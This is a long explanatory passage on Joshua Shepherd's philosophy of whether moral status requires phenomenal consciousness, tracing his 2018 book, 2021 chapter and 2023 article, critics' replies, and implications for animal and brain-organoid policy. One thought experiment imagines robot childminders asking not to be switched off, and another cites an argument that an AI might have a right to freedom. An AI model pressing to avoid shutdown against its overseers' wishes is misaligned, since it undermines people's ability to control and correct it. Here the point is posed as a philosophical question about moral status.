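# Joshua Shepherd on whether moral status beyond humans requires phenomenal consciousness

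## Shepherd's view from 2018 to 2021: a mental life has value only through felt experience

A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, not only because of what others want or need. Few people doubt that human beings have it. Philosophers disagree about which other beings have it and why. A popular answer is that only conscious beings do, so nobody can wrong a being that experiences nothing. Joshua Shepherd first defended a demanding version of this answer and later doubted that it was secure enough to guide policy.

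Shepherd is a philosopher of mind and action at the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona, employed by the Catalan research institution ICREA. He earned his doctorate at Florida State University and held fellowships at Oxford before moving to Carleton University in Ottawa. He set out his early view in a short book, *Consciousness and Moral Status* (2018).

### Consciousness, value and Siewert's choice

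Shepherd is concerned with phenomenal consciousness. A mental state is phenomenally conscious when there is something it is like to be in it. He illustrates this with what a person regains on waking from dreamless sleep, which is a shifting field of sights, sounds, aches, worries and perhaps a song stuck in the head. Some experiences also have valence, a positive or negative feel, as pleasure, pain, joy and boredom do. Sentience is the capacity for experiences with valence. In principle, a being could be conscious without being sentient if it saw colours and heard sounds but none of its experiences ever felt good or bad.

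Shepherd also relies on a distinction between two kinds of value. A thing has non-derivative value if it is valuable in its own right, and derivative value if it is valuable because it is useful for something else. In his example, the taste of fried okra is good in its own right, while the fryer is good because nobody can make the okra without it.

In 1998, the philosopher Charles Siewert proposed a way to find out whether consciousness has value in its own right. Suppose you can either continue the conscious life you expect or undergo a procedure that permanently removes all conscious experience but leaves you every other benefit you thought came with it. After the procedure, you would still believe things, make plans, react emotionally and judge brie better than cheddar. You would be what philosophers call a zombie, an imagined being that functions like a human but has no conscious experience.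 Siewert concludes that if you would still rather stay conscious, you value consciousness for its own sake.

Shepherd expects a fairly strong majority to make that choice, and notes that many people find the procedure as chilling as death, but he does not build on the case. Neil Levy, another philosopher, had objected that the zombie loses less than it seems to, because it responds to colour and timbre just as its conscious twin does and so must have some kind of grasp of them. Levy finds it very hard to judge how much the missing experience matters. Other philosophers deny that anyone can conceive of a zombie. Siewert's choice also does not show which feature of consciousness has value. Shepherd argues that it cannot be the bare fact that there is something it is like to have an experience, because that is true of agony as well as delight.

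### Feeling as the source of value

Shepherd starts from an unusual definition of moral status. On this definition, an entity has moral status if and only if it bears non-derivative value by its nature, through the properties that make it what it is. How it bears that value largely determines what reasons there are to treat it one way or another. Working out which beings have moral status therefore requires first working out what has value. The definition is broad enough to include a river or a work of art if it had the right sort of value, and Shepherd does not rule this out.

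Shepherd's account of value in minds begins with the Affective-Evaluative Claim, which says that a conscious experience has some non-derivative value if and only if it has "evaluative phenomenal properties that essentially contain affective phenomenal properties". An experience is evaluative when an appraisal of something is part of what the experience is like. It is affective when it involves pleasure, pain or emotion, such as the painfulness of a stubbed toe or the sinking feeling in grief. The claim requires both. Appraisal alone is not enough, because a drinker can consciously judge that a beer is flat, and Shepherd sees no value in merely having that thought. The value can be negative, as in agony, or positive, as in joy.

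He supports the claim with two cases. Koharu is an expert wine taster who has been suffering from flat affect. She still recognises and describes wines very accurately, but she neither likes nor dislikes the taste, and she tells a friend that there is just nothing good about it. Saanvi, a tourist who has never thought much about art, wanders into a dim room of Rothko paintings in London and finds herself weeping in front of a dark red rectangle. Her response involves hardly any judgment. Shepherd holds that Koharu's experience is neither good nor bad and that Saanvi's is highly valuable.

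Shepherd offers these cases as demonstrations, following John Stuart Mill's view that argument about what is good has to end in something people accept without proof. Koharu's case will not persuade a reader who finds some worth in her discernment. Shepherd also claims that no experience without feeling has value, but his evidence for this is a handful of cases like hers. Even if her joyless tasting has no value, other experiences without feeling might have some.

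Shepherd thinks hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain count, is right about some experiences but incomplete. If grief were reduced to a bad feeling, with no awareness of who had died, it would still be bad, but far less bad than mourning someone you loved. So an experience needs feeling to have any value, and if it has feeling, its other parts (perceptions, memories, thoughts) help determine that value. An experience need not be accurate to have value. A traveller who wrongly believes for several days that their child has died goes through something terrible.

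### Why non-conscious states get no value

The Affective-Evaluative Claim concerns only conscious experiences, so it leaves open the possibility that a preference or an emotion nobody consciously feels also has value. Shepherd rules this out with the Strong Evaluative Claim, according to which a subject's mental life contains some non-derivative value if and only if it contains conscious episodes of the felt, evaluative kind.

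Shepherd introduces the issue with a story set in the near future, in which wealthy parents leave their children with robot childminders that are about as intelligent as adults and more patient. Sometimes a robot asks not to be turned off for the evening, or asks to take the children further from home than the parents want. The parents wonder whether it is cruel to refuse. They feel worse when a robot ages and they have to decide whether to recycle it, and those who believe the robots are conscious feel the guiltiest. If the value in a mental life did not depend on consciousness, these parents would be worrying about the wrong thing. Shepherd thinks they are right to care whether the robots are conscious, and that this ordinary conviction needs an argument.

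Shepherd's argument relies on a notion he calls presence. Only the conscious events in a person's mental life are present to her, or "before her mind", a phrase he associates with Bertrand Russell. For an event to be present is for there to be something it is like to have it. Shepherd reports that he looked for something outside conscious experience that is present in this way and found no example. He adds that a mental state has non-derivative value only if it is present to its subject. An emotion that nobody consciously feels may be useful, but it has no value in its own right because it is not present to anyone.

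The argument depends on that last premise, which Shepherd defends with an example from the philosopher Connie Rosati. A beautiful woman is the only person in a world full of beauty, and she never wakes up. If good things occurred in a life merely by being nearby, we would have some reason to redecorate the rooms of permanently comatose patients and pipe in music, and Rosati finds it dubious at best that we do. In a second version, the woman wakes and becomes aware of everything around her, but is completely indifferent to it. Awareness doesn't seem to be enough to add value to her life either. Shepherd's claim gives the expected answer in both cases. The sleeper has no experiences and the indifferent woman has experiences without feeling, so neither life contains the value in question.

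The sleeping Beauty example is a weak case against the value of non-conscious minds, however. Beauty lacks consciousness, but she also wants nothing, pursues nothing and responds to nothing, so we cannot tell which of these absences explains why her life lacks value. Shepherd conceded in the University of Oxford talk that the example "doesn't quite answer the question", and he replaced her with a zombie Sleeping Beauty who wakes up and moves about in her beautiful world without being conscious. He still judged that her life contains no non-derivative value, but this time he had only intuition to support him, and he said he held the view "without a ton of confidence". In his experience few people disagreed, though Levy did.

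### Comparing one kind of mind with another

If felt experience is what gives a mental life its value, a pig, a person and a machine might differ in how much value their lives can have. Shepherd compares them by their "evaluative space", roughly the range of felt evaluations each is capable of. In the 2018 book he describes this space in two ways.

The size of a being's evaluative space depends on the number, type and subtlety of its capacities for feeling and appraisal. A creature with eight crude capacities has a larger space than one with four subtle capacities when measured by number, but a smaller one when measured by subtlety. A composer can probably get more out of a Debussy étude than a small child can, but the child may well get more out of a game of tag than the composer gets out of squash.

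Internal coherence depends on how well memory, learning and reasoning connect one part of the space with another. Horses can learn something with one eye and recognise it with the other, while rabbits and pigeons do badly at this, which suggests that the experience of rabbits and pigeons is less coherent. Shepherd holds that the potential for both good and bad experiences increases with the size of the space and, at least up to some threshold, with its coherence. He doubts that the value in different minds can be measured on a single scale. Asking which of two very different minds contains more value may be like asking whether a Paul Klee painting contains more beauty than a poem.

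Shepherd applies this view in the chapter on machines. He sets aside how anyone could tell that a machine is conscious and asks what would follow if one were. His main point is that intelligence differs from evaluative sophistication. A close emulation of a human brain would probably have about the same potential for valuable experience as a human, and he wants rigorous public scrutiny of any purpose people might have for it. Many other machines could perform a range of tasks very well with hardly any evaluative life. Even if such a machine were conscious, its experience might be similar in value to a very simple animal's.

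The kind of experience a machine has, if any, may depend on how its goals relate to what it must do to reach them. Shepherd suggests that pain is painful because evolution gave animals the goal of avoiding bodily damage. A clever system that can reach its goals in simple ways may not need anything like pain. But a machine that designs buildings might develop a rich sensitivity to materials and their uses, and find a great deal of value in assessing a new site.

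This puts Shepherd at odds with Nicholas Agar, a philosopher who argued that beings far more intelligent than humans could have a higher moral status. Agar assumed that practical reasoning gives humans their status, so better reasoners would have more. Shepherd replies that a machine built only to take in his problems and put out the best course of action would then have a status close to his own, which he finds absurd. The assumption, he writes, "fetishizes smarts". He accepts that beings with a higher status are possible, because their evaluative spaces could be richer. He adds that if such beings existed and only they or humans could survive, it might make sense to both sides that the higher-status beings should live.

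The same reasoning mostly supports giving animals a higher moral status. Shepherd holds that language, rationality and self-consciousness, which philosophers often cite to rank humans above animals, may amplify the value of some beings' experiences but are not required for value. He also rejects Jeff McMahan's proposal that death harms an animal less because its mind is only weakly connected to its own future. A woman whose brain rewired so quickly that she lost and replaced her skills, languages and interests every 10 to 12 months would have a less unified mind over time than many animals do. Killing her would still be as wrong as killing anyone else.

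Shepherd is drawn instead to an account on which killing is wrong because of the value that a being's experience can contain. He admits he has no special method for deciding how much evaluative sophistication is enough. One consistent policy would be to recognise "incalculable worth" in all but the simplest and dullest conscious minds, and he grants that this would require radically reforming how people treat animals. Differences between evaluative spaces would then matter mainly in extreme situations where someone must choose which being dies.

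### What the book left open

In 2018 Shepherd left open whether moral status could have grounds other than consciousness. A footnote allows that a conscious subject could bear non-derivative value in other ways, and his definition does not exclude ecosystems and artefacts. At Oxford he mentioned friends in Colorado who ascribe non-derivative value to wilderness, and said he did not want to argue against them.

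This opening is narrow because the Strong Evaluative Claim covers everything in a mental life. A zombie's plans, attachments and achievements could not give it moral status as parts of its mind. If a zombie mattered at all, it would have to be for something other than its mental life, roughly as a river might matter.

### Richness and degrees in the 2021 chapter

Shepherd's *The moral status of conscious subjects* (2021), a chapter in a collection on moral status, restates both claims and says more about method. Many theorists take what he calls a members-first approach. They begin with the judgment that humans have full moral status, or are at least the clearest case of it, and then look for the feature that explains why. They have proposed self-consciousness, the capacity to suffer, intentional agency, the genetic basis for moral agency and several other features, with little agreement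 on which is correct. If humans are the wrong model to start from, this search may be misguided. Shepherd recommends a value-first approach, in which theorists first work out what is valuable in the lives of beings that might have moral status, and only then ask who has it and to what degree.

With the new order, the theory still relies on intuitions, but they are now about what is worth having in a mind, such as the verdict on Koharu's wine, rather than about who matters. Shepherd also uses Andrew Lee's example of a creature whose whole mental life is a faint experience of brightness, and he agrees with Lee that there is no value in it.

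The chapter also refines the idea of an evaluative space. Shepherd now speaks of phenomenal richness, which he measures by size, complexity and coherence. Size is how many properties, and types of property, a subject can experience across all her experiences. Complexity is how many she can bring together within a single experience. Coherence is how well her experiences make sense in relation to one another, so that they have some structure and narrative over time. He compares the subject to a painter whose results depend partly on skill and partly on the brushes and colours available. The skill stands for her capacities for feeling and evaluation, and the materials stand for the rest of her psychology.

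The chapter does not rank the three measures. In the University of Oxford talk, Shepherd had guessed that complexity matters more than size, and that coherence probably matters more than either. He imagined an intelligence that runs a huge number of unconnected tasks in parallel, and suspected that it might be a disjointed series of operations and hardly a subject.

Richness is hard to measure in practice. Researchers can stimulate a human brain magnetically and score the complexity of its response. The score distinguishes wakefulness from non-REM sleep and helps to tell apart patients with different brain injuries, but researchers cannot yet use it to compare different kinds of minds. Shepherd wants any precautionary rule for protecting animals to take degrees of richness into account, but he describes his own draft of such a standard as "rough and painfully speculative". Peter Godfrey-Smith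 has suggested that spiders may have sophisticated perception but little motivating feeling, and that gastropods such as snails may be the reverse. If so, a legislator who accepted Shepherd's framework might give snails priority over spiders.

Richness also poses a problem for the idea of full moral status, a top level that all humans are supposed to share and no being can exceed. If the value of conscious experience is the chief ground of moral status, that ground comes in degrees and has no obvious upper limit. Any line that marks the top level needs a justification, and some possible minds would lie well beyond it. It is also not obvious that humans stand above many other animals. Shepherd thinks that depends on what the sciences of human and animal minds eventually find. He does not claim to have refuted full moral status, but he thinks there is a presumption against needing it. He suggests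 that a practical rule giving full protection to every being whose experience reaches a certain level of richness might accomplish just as much.

Shepherd treats the framework as optional. He allows that someone might prefer to protect all sentient animals regardless of degree. Citing Levy, he adds that someone might instead drop the concern with consciousness and go by functional sophistication alone.

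## The 2023 article: three arguments against requiring consciousness

Two years later, Shepherd took the possibility of moral status without consciousness much more seriously. His *Non-human moral status* (2023) appeared in AJOB Neuroscience as a target article, which the journal publishes with replies. He calls the view that consciousness is necessary for moral status the "judgment of necessity" and argues that it is "not secure enough to guide policy" on non-humans.

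Shepherd thinks policymakers should take seriously the possibility that psychological features independent of consciousness are enough for moral status. He does not claim that zombies matter morally, or that it is false that moral status requires consciousness. He is still drawn to the intuition that it does, but he has less confidence in it than he once had. Someone could accept all of this and still believe, on balance, that only conscious beings matter.

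Shepherd's question is also separate from the problem of finding out which beings are conscious. He considers that problem serious, but solving it would not settle whether moral status requires consciousness. Suppose a perfect consciousness detector showed that some clever machine experienced nothing. Anyone who accepts the judgment of necessity could conclude that the machine had no moral status. Shepherd would still want to know whether its plans and relationships mattered.

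### Six views of what consciousness contributes

Shepherd sorts the possible views into six families. The first three are consciousness-based, meaning that an entity must be conscious to have moral status on psychological grounds.

| Family | Role of consciousness in moral status | Consciousness-based? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Necessary, but something more is needed, such as memory, planning or feelings of pleasure and pain | Yes |
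| 2 | Necessary and sufficient for some status, though other features can raise the level | Yes |
| 3 | Necessary and sufficient, and the only thing that affects the level | Yes |
| 4 | Irrelevant | No |
| 5 | Neither necessary nor sufficient, but it can raise the level | No |
| 6 | Sufficient, but not necessary | No |

Shepherd's own 2018 view belongs in the first family because it required feeling as well as consciousness. He estimates that a significant majority of philosophers and bioethicists hold one of the first three views. He knows of nobody who defends the fifth in print. The sixth is the most popular alternative. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Vincent Conitzer, for example, argue that an AI that feels no pain might still have a right to freedom because it uses information to make choices and seek goals. Shepherd sees little reason to say this about AI but deny it about animals.

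### If consciousness is an illusion

Illusionism is the view that phenomenal consciousness only seems to exist. According to the philosopher Keith Frankish, people believe there is something it is like to be in pain because they systematically misrepresent their own mental states. Shepherd asks what would follow for moral status if illusionism were true, without endorsing it.

An illusionist could conclude that nobody has moral status. Shepherd sets that option aside and supposes that humans matter for some other reason. Many philosophers would then have been wrong to think that moral status requires phenomenal consciousness, and an illusionist can explain their mistake. Through introspection, people do notice things that matter, such as pains, the recognition of having achieved a goal, and the pursuit of their own projects. But they cannot clearly separate these things from the phenomenal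 properties that seem to come with them, so they think the phenomenal properties are what matters. An illusionist therefore has reason to distrust the judgment that phenomenal consciousness is necessary.

Walter Veit and Heather Browning, who both study animal sentience, answered each of Shepherd's three arguments in *Defending Sentientism* (2023). They think he has misread the illusionists. On their reading, Frankish and Daniel Dennett accept that consciousness and suffering exist but deny that these are what philosophers usually take them to be. Veit and Browning themselves hold a view close to illusionism, and they see no conflict between it and their view that only beings with good or bad feelings have moral status.

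One can hold both without contradiction. But Veit and Browning also grant that the argument works against anyone who makes phenomenal properties, narrowly understood, necessary for moral status, which is the requirement Shepherd was attacking. They defend a requirement of suffering instead, and they treat suffering as a real state that people misdescribe as phenomenal. Illusionists call such states quasi-phenomenal. Veit and Browning therefore give up the phenomenal requirement, although in practice the new one could exclude the same animals and machines. Whether it should exclude them depends on why quasi-phenomenal states would matter more than other mental states.

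François Kammerer had already argued in *Ethics without sentience* (2022) that quasi-phenomenal states probably do not have special moral importance. He starts from materialism, the view that minds are nothing more than ordinary physical processes. He argues that if materialism is true, consciousness either does not exist or is a physical process quite unlike what introspection suggests. He gives two reasons to doubt that such a process has any special moral importance, and says that both apply equally to quasi-phenomenal states.

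One reason concerns justification. When people attend to a pain, its badness seems beyond doubt, far more certain than most moral beliefs. But if introspection misleads them into thinking that pain is simple, non-physical and immediately known, they can no longer rely on it so confidently to judge pain's value. Kammerer concludes that the belief that pain is bad because of how it feels is at least as open to doubt as other moral impressions, though he does not conclude that pain is fine.

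Kammerer's other reason is that consciousness may often be indeterminate. If consciousness is a physical process, the word "consciousness" refers to whatever in the human brain best matches people's introspective reports. Suppose this turned out to be the broadcasting of information to many brain systems. In humans, the broadcasting comes with certain activity in the cortex, so the reports match both equally well. A machine might have the broadcasting but no cortex. Kammerer argues that no further fact would settle whether the machine was conscious, so people would have to decide how to use the word, and moral status should not depend on such a decision. He suggests desire as a better basis for moral status. On that view, an animal's pain is bad because the animal wants it to stop, and researchers can define desire by what desire does.

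Leonard Dung rejected both arguments in *Preserving the Normative Significance of Sentience* (2024). He points out that introspection is reliable about some things, such as whether one is in pain, though it goes wrong when it presents experience as non-physical. He counts the judgment that a pain is bad among the reliable ones, because it amounts to something like "whatever this is, it's bad" and assumes nothing about what pain is made of. On indeterminacy, he argues that people's general conception of consciousness can help fix what the word refers to, much as "clear, odourless liquid" helps to pick out water. Some borderline cases would remain, but any physical basis for moral status has those, including desire.

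Kammerer (2024), in *Sentientism still under threat*, replies that people's intuitions about consciousness conflict. Many think that a nation of people acting out a brain's organisation would not be conscious, which favours the cortex. Many also think a person would stay conscious if silicon parts gradually replaced her neurons, which favours the broadcasting. He compares trust in introspection to trust in the Bible. A reader who takes the Bible to be partly accurate history can still trust it after finding one mistake, but a reader who takes it to be infallible cannot, and people's confidence in the value of conscious states was closer to the second reader's. Kammerer admits it is hard to say how much justification is left.

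Even if Dung won every point in this exchange, it would not follow that consciousness is necessary for moral status. He defends only the claim that consciousness sometimes contributes to moral status or value in its own right, and he allows that other properties may contribute too, which is compatible with Shepherd's sixth family. Kammerer argues for more than Shepherd needs. The illusionist argument gives people who accept illusionism, or something close to it, a reason to be less sure that experience is what matters, but it has no force against someone who thinks consciousness is real and irreducible. Levy (2024), in *Consciousness Ain't All That*, shares Shepherd's doubts about consciousness but avoids relying on illusionism because even its weak forms are minority views.

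### What introspection cannot reach

The argument from human ignorance applies to a much wider group. People who wonder whether a non-conscious mind could contain anything of value usually start by asking whether what is valuable in their own mental lives would still be there without consciousness. Shepherd objects that introspection shows them only the conscious part of their minds, so if non-conscious mentality had value in its own right, they could not discover it this way. They imagine their mental lives without consciousness and conclude too quickly that nothing in them would matter.

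Shepherd can accept that zombies are conceivable. A person may be able to describe a zombie without contradiction and still be unable to grasp whatever might be valuable in its life. Human desire, pleasure and self-awareness are usually closely tied to consciousness, so people have little to draw on when they try to imagine a creature that has them without being conscious.

An obvious objection is that people have unconscious pains and desires, and these do not seem to bother them. Shepherd takes his answer from Peter Carruthers's *Sympathy and subjectivity* (1999). Carruthers thought that most animals have no conscious mental states, because they cannot think about their own thoughts, and he asked whether sympathy for them still made sense. In earlier work he had imagined Penelope, a woman whose leg pains are never conscious. She rubs the sore place and sometimes screams, but she is aware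 of no pain and is not distressed. He had concluded that her pains do not call for sympathy.

In 1999 Carruthers withdrew the example. He argued that conscious people identify only with their conscious desires, so any others will seem to lie "outside of themselves". Penelope knows about her pains only by interpreting her own behaviour, so she is no better placed than a bystander to say whether they harm her.

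Carruthers replaced Penelope with Phenumb, who has conscious desires but feels nothing when he satisfies them or fails to. If Phenumb is struggling with a project and begs for help, it seems right to want to help him, even though he will feel no satisfaction. Carruthers concludes that the most basic psychological harm is thwarted agency, and he extends this to desires that are not conscious. It is bad for Phenumb to want something and believe he has not got it, and an animal can be in the same position without knowing that it has a desire.

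The case of Phenumb is better evidence about feeling than about consciousness, because he is conscious throughout, and someone might think his failures matter only because they happen to a conscious person. Carruthers also claims less than a defender of moral status without consciousness would need. He argues that sympathy for non-conscious desires can be appropriate but leaves open whether morality requires it. In a note he says consciousness may make all the difference to what morality requires.

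Veit and Browning deny that ignorance is the problem. They say that "pain" and "pleasure" are words for felt states, and that scientists use other terms, such as nociception, for unconscious processes. More seriously, they do not see why an unfelt evaluation should matter to the system that makes it. Simple machines can evaluate things, and people do not usually think this matters morally. Avoiding damage may help an organism survive, but that does not explain why the damage matters morally. They think critics of the consciousness requirement need to explain why it does, and that moral philosophers have not found a plausible argument in centuries of work.

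This is a good reply to anyone who moves from "we could not tell whether such states matter" to "they matter". If ignorance supported that conclusion, it would also support moral status for thermostats, since nobody can introspect a thermostat. But Shepherd needs only the claim that we lack support for confidently denying that such states matter, and the reply does not provide that support. When Veit and Browning say that a state gets its value from how it feels, they seem to rely on the kind of judgment he has questioned. A general theoretical argument against the value of non-conscious states would avoid this problem, and Shepherd allows that someone might offer one.

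Levy adds a different reason for caution. In the philosopher Uriah Kriegel's version of Siewert's choice, God offers to satisfy all your desires in return for your consciousness. Kriegel thinks that accepting would be as bad for him as dying and leaving a duplicate behind. Levy suspects that the Greeks of Homer's time, who prized glory above life, might have accepted for their own sakes. If so, Kriegel's reaction may reflect his own period as much as the value of consciousness. Levy admits he is not a classicist, and he does not treat the point as settled.

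The argument from ignorance also weakens part of Shepherd's earlier case. It has little effect on the comparison between Koharu and Saanvi, because both have conscious experiences and introspection gives readers some idea of each. But it undermines his support for the Strong Evaluative Claim, according to which nothing non-conscious in a mental life has value. Shepherd searched for anything present to him outside conscious experience, but he could only ever have found conscious states this way, so the search could not show that non-conscious states lacked value. His verdict on the zombie Sleeping Beauty is even less secure, because it rested on intuition alone.

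### Goods that may not need consciousness

In the argument from positive goods, Shepherd uses objective list theories of well-being to suggest what non-conscious minds might contain that has value. On these theories, a life goes well when it contains certain goods. Common suggestions are knowledge, achievement, self-respect, relationships of care and the satisfaction of desires. In humans, consciousness plays some part in all of these, as it does in most of what humans do, but Shepherd argues that nobody currently knows it to be essential to any of them. If it is not, a non-conscious being could have these goods, and could have moral status because of them.

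Shepherd thinks this is easy to miss because discussions of moral status often begin with suffering. Agony does seem bad because of how it feels, so a being that feels nothing appears to have nothing at stake. It is less obvious that the value of an achievement lies in a feeling.

Shepherd compares two creatures, neither of them conscious. One is something like a snail, with about 60,000 neurons to a human's 86 billion, and is capable of mating, crude learning and some flexibility in behaviour. The other acquires knowledge, rears its young, cares for others and carries out long-term plans, or at least does things closely analogous to these. Shepherd asks whether it would be all right to exterminate either one to clear a field for a mediocre music festival. On a consciousness-based view it would, just as it is all right to move rocks and uproot trees. He expects many readers to accept this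 for the snail-like creature, but he leans towards thinking that the sophisticated one deserves protection.

Since neither creature is conscious, consciousness cannot explain why a reader would treat them differently, but other things could. It is hard to picture a creature raising its children without half believing that it feels something, even when told that it doesn't. Readers may also dislike destroying anything intricate. They would object to demolishing a cathedral for a music festival without thinking that this wronged the cathedral.

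Shepherd's other case is a helper modelled on Klara, the artificial friend in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun* (2021). The helper is not conscious, has a limited lifespan, and desperately wants to do a series of things that will put certain people in a position to succeed. Shepherd thinks arbitrary interference would be wrong because of the moral quality of the helper's goals. He adds that some of his own projects involve helping others, and that the success of those projects matters to the value of his life apart from anything he feels about them.

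In this case, stopping the helper also deprives the people it would have helped, and that may be all that is wrong with stopping it. A cleaner test would add someone else ready to give exactly the same help. Those people would then lose nothing if the helper were stopped, and the only remaining question would be whether stopping it wronged the helper, an intuition that is much less firm.

Veit and Browning object that philosophers do not agree on what belongs on the list of goods, and that Shepherd picks items by intuition after criticising others for relying on it. They also worry about telling other beings what is good for them regardless of what those beings like, and they expect lists made by humans to favour human concerns. Their main objection is that a list of goods does not settle whom the goods are good for. Someone can hold that knowledge and friendship make a life go better, but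 only for conscious beings.

The complaint about intuition is partly fair, because intuitions about non-conscious creatures are no more trustworthy when they support Shepherd. But he uses them only to lower confidence that moral status requires consciousness, and a reader's hesitation about the sophisticated creature is enough for that.

The main objection is that showing achievement is good for conscious beings does not show that it is good for anything else. That is true, but someone who restricts the goods to conscious beings without giving a reason has assumed the judgment of necessity. Even Willem van der Deijl, who defends a version of the view that all and only conscious beings have moral status in *Sentientism and the Welfare Level View* (2025), sees a difficulty here. He grants that a computer seems able to possess knowledge, and that a robot may beat the best human player at the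 board game Go. Unless everything that makes a life go well is closely tied to consciousness, it is unclear why well-being should require it.

In *Sentience and Moral Status* (forthcoming), David Chalmers suggests that things are genuinely meaningful only to a conscious being. Friendship and knowledge could then be good only for conscious beings, even if the value of these goods goes beyond the value of experience. This would explain the restriction that Veit and Browning want. But Chalmers calls the explanation speculative and does not think it obvious that moral status requires consciousness.

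Levy questions a related proposal by Gwen Bradford, who suggests that consciousness unites an agent with her achievements by bringing them into her experience. He asks why uniting them requires phenomenal consciousness, when access consciousness might do it just as well. Access consciousness is the availability of information to the systems that make up an agent, and a being could have it without experiencing anything.

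Carruthers offers another way to decide whom a good is good for. He holds that an agent is harmed when its own desires are frustrated, at least when it believes that they have been. The helper wants its plan to succeed, so a failure it knew about would be bad for it whether or not success was on anyone's list of objective goods. Shepherd cannot simply add this to his own argument, because Carruthers rejects objective list theories, which he thinks commit their defenders to moral values that exist independently of human attitudes and reason.

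Veit and Browning also complain that Shepherd makes no positive case for anything besides consciousness. They would treat cognitive sophistication as evidence of how much a being can feel, without giving it moral weight of its own. Shepherd mentions self-awareness, affective states and the ability to plan as possible grounds of moral status, but he says that choosing among them is largely beyond the scope of his article. Until someone chooses, his argument gives no basis for distinguishing the sophisticated creature from the snail-like one, or from a program that plays Go.

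## What the 2023 article asks of policy on animals and brain organoids

Shepherd does not expect his three arguments to make many people fully abandon the view that moral status requires consciousness, so he adds a fourth, about what to do while in doubt. A person can tentatively believe that only conscious beings matter and still support laws that protect some beings on grounds other than consciousness.

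Shepherd observes that philosophers who lean towards a view often treat it as true, because they are trying to build a coherent picture of the world. He thinks this is fine in philosophy, but in policy he would rather rely on features that nearly everyone agrees are important. Where people disagree, they have to compromise, and they should consider both how many people hold each view and how confident those people are. People who are unsure of their view should be more willing to give ground, especially when a mistake could be serious.

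Shepherd declines to "put an artificial number" on how unsure they need to be. Some invented figures, which are not his, show how the reasoning might work. Suppose there is a 5% chance that some entity is conscious and a 20% chance that moral status does not require consciousness. Suppose also that if it does not, there is a 50% chance that the entity's other features are enough. Someone who is certain that consciousness is required gives the entity a 5% chance of mattering. Someone with these doubts should give it a higher one:

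0.05 + 0.95 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.145

That is 14.5%, nearly three times as high. The calculation assumes that consciousness is enough for some moral status, which Shepherd denied in 2018 because he also required feeling. It also assumes that the questions are independent, meaning that finding out whether the entity is conscious would not change the odds that consciousness is required. The result is only the chance that the entity has some moral status, not a measure of how much it has.

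Such doubts matter most for entities that are sophisticated but probably not conscious. If a crab has a 60% chance of being conscious and the other figures stay the same, its chance of mattering morally rises only from 60% to 64%. If an entity is so simple that its other features have a 1% chance of being enough for it to matter morally, its chance rises from 5% to about 5.2%.

The figures also leave out how much harm a mistake would do. Shepherd says the stakes are high, but he does not compare the harm of neglecting a being that matters with the harm of protecting one that doesn't. A 14.5% chance might be a good reason not to destroy something for convenience but a poor reason to give up promising medical research.

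### Rewriting a precautionary rule for animals

Legislators already face a similar problem, because they do not know which animals can feel. In 2017 the philosopher Jonathan Birch proposed a precautionary principle with two parts. Under his evidence rule, one credible indicator of sentience in a single species is enough to treat its whole order as sentient, if sound experiments find it with statistical significance. Crabs, lobsters and shrimps all belong to the order Decapoda, so good evidence about one species of crab would be enough for all of them. Under his action rule, lawmakers should aim to protect every animal that meets this standard. As Shepherd explained in his 2021 chapter, Birch thinks that once the evidence is good enough, lawmakers should not delay protection while they weigh it against other policy goals.

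The philosopher Colin Klein replied that lawmakers sometimes have to make trade-offs, for example when experiments on decapods might help to cure cancer. In 2021, Shepherd wanted the rule to reflect degrees of richness partly because of such trade-offs.

In the 2023 article, Shepherd still finds the precautionary approach promising, but he says it would have to change in three ways if people became less sure that moral status requires consciousness. First, the evidence rule would need to draw on more than the science of consciousness, because an animal might have other morally important features even without solid evidence that it was sentient. Second, the action rule might need to cover animals that either are sentient or have enough of these other features. Third, when lawmakers weigh the interests of one kind of animal against another's, they might have to compare these features as well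 as the animals' experiences.

This last change could undo the priority that Shepherd's 2021 framework might have given snails over spiders, because a spider's skill at tracking its surroundings might now count in its favour.

Shepherd points out that studies of "levels" or "dimensions" of consciousness often describe psychological capacities from the outside, so researchers who cared about the capacities themselves could still use much of what these studies found.

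Shepherd does not write out the revised rules, and the evidence rule would be difficult to extend. Birch can accept a single indicator because an indicator is a sign of something hidden. If an animal nurses a wound, this matters to him as evidence that it may be in pain. On the new approach, however, planning might matter in itself. If experiments proved that a spider plans its route to its prey, lawmakers would still not know whether that kind of planning gives the spider moral status, and they could not find out from further experiments on spiders. They would need a rule specifying which capacities count and how much of each is enough.

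### What Shepherd had said about organoids

Shepherd's second example is the brain organoid, a small three-dimensional tissue that researchers grow from stem cells to model part of a brain. He had written about organoids several times before, mainly about whether they might be conscious. In a short commentary in 2018, he doubted that a theory of consciousness would help answer this question, because theorists disagree so widely. He thought it better to borrow concepts from research on patients with brain injuries.

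Four years later Shepherd co-wrote a paper that tried to avoid the question. *Human Brain Organoids and Consciousness* (Niikawa, Hayashi and colleagues, 2022) describes the organoids of the time as at most about the size of a pea or a honeybee's brain. They lacked blood vessels, and their electrical activity did not respond to sensory input or produce behaviour. Even so, some theories implied that they might be conscious. Integrated information theory, which says that consciousness depends on how a system's parts causally combine information, allows for consciousness in very simple systems. Enactive theories rule out consciousness in an organoid in a dish because they require a body that interacts skilfully with its environment.

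Niikawa and colleagues propose that when theorists disagree about whether something is conscious, and treating it as non-conscious would do it more harm than good, people should assume that it is conscious. At this stage they count only harms and benefits to the entity itself. Harm to others, such as patients who need a new drug, can be a reason to set the assumption aside later. On that assumption, researchers can ask what kinds of experience an organoid could have, especially whether any could feel good or bad. The answer helps determine how much moral consideration the organoid should get.

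A regulator who followed this cautious approach would already be protecting many things that are probably not conscious. Shepherd's 2023 proposal may still be needed, though, because the amount of protection depends on what the organoid might experience. If an organoid could have only faint sensations that felt neither good nor bad, this approach would give little reason to protect it, however capable it was in other ways.

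### A rule based on consciousness

In 2023 Shepherd criticised the idea that regulators need extra rules only for organoids that are, or might be, conscious. His example was Koplin and Savulescu's *Moral Limits of Brain Organoid Research* (2020). Citing Shepherd's 2018 book, they draw the line at phenomenal consciousness because they think an organoid cannot suffer or have any moral status without it.

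Koplin and Savulescu's proposal has three tiers. The lowest covers organoids that could not plausibly be conscious, which researchers can treat under the existing rules for stem cells and human tissue. When Koplin and Savulescu were writing, the Australian and American rules dealt with matters such as the tissue's source and handling, but set no limits for the organoid's own sake.

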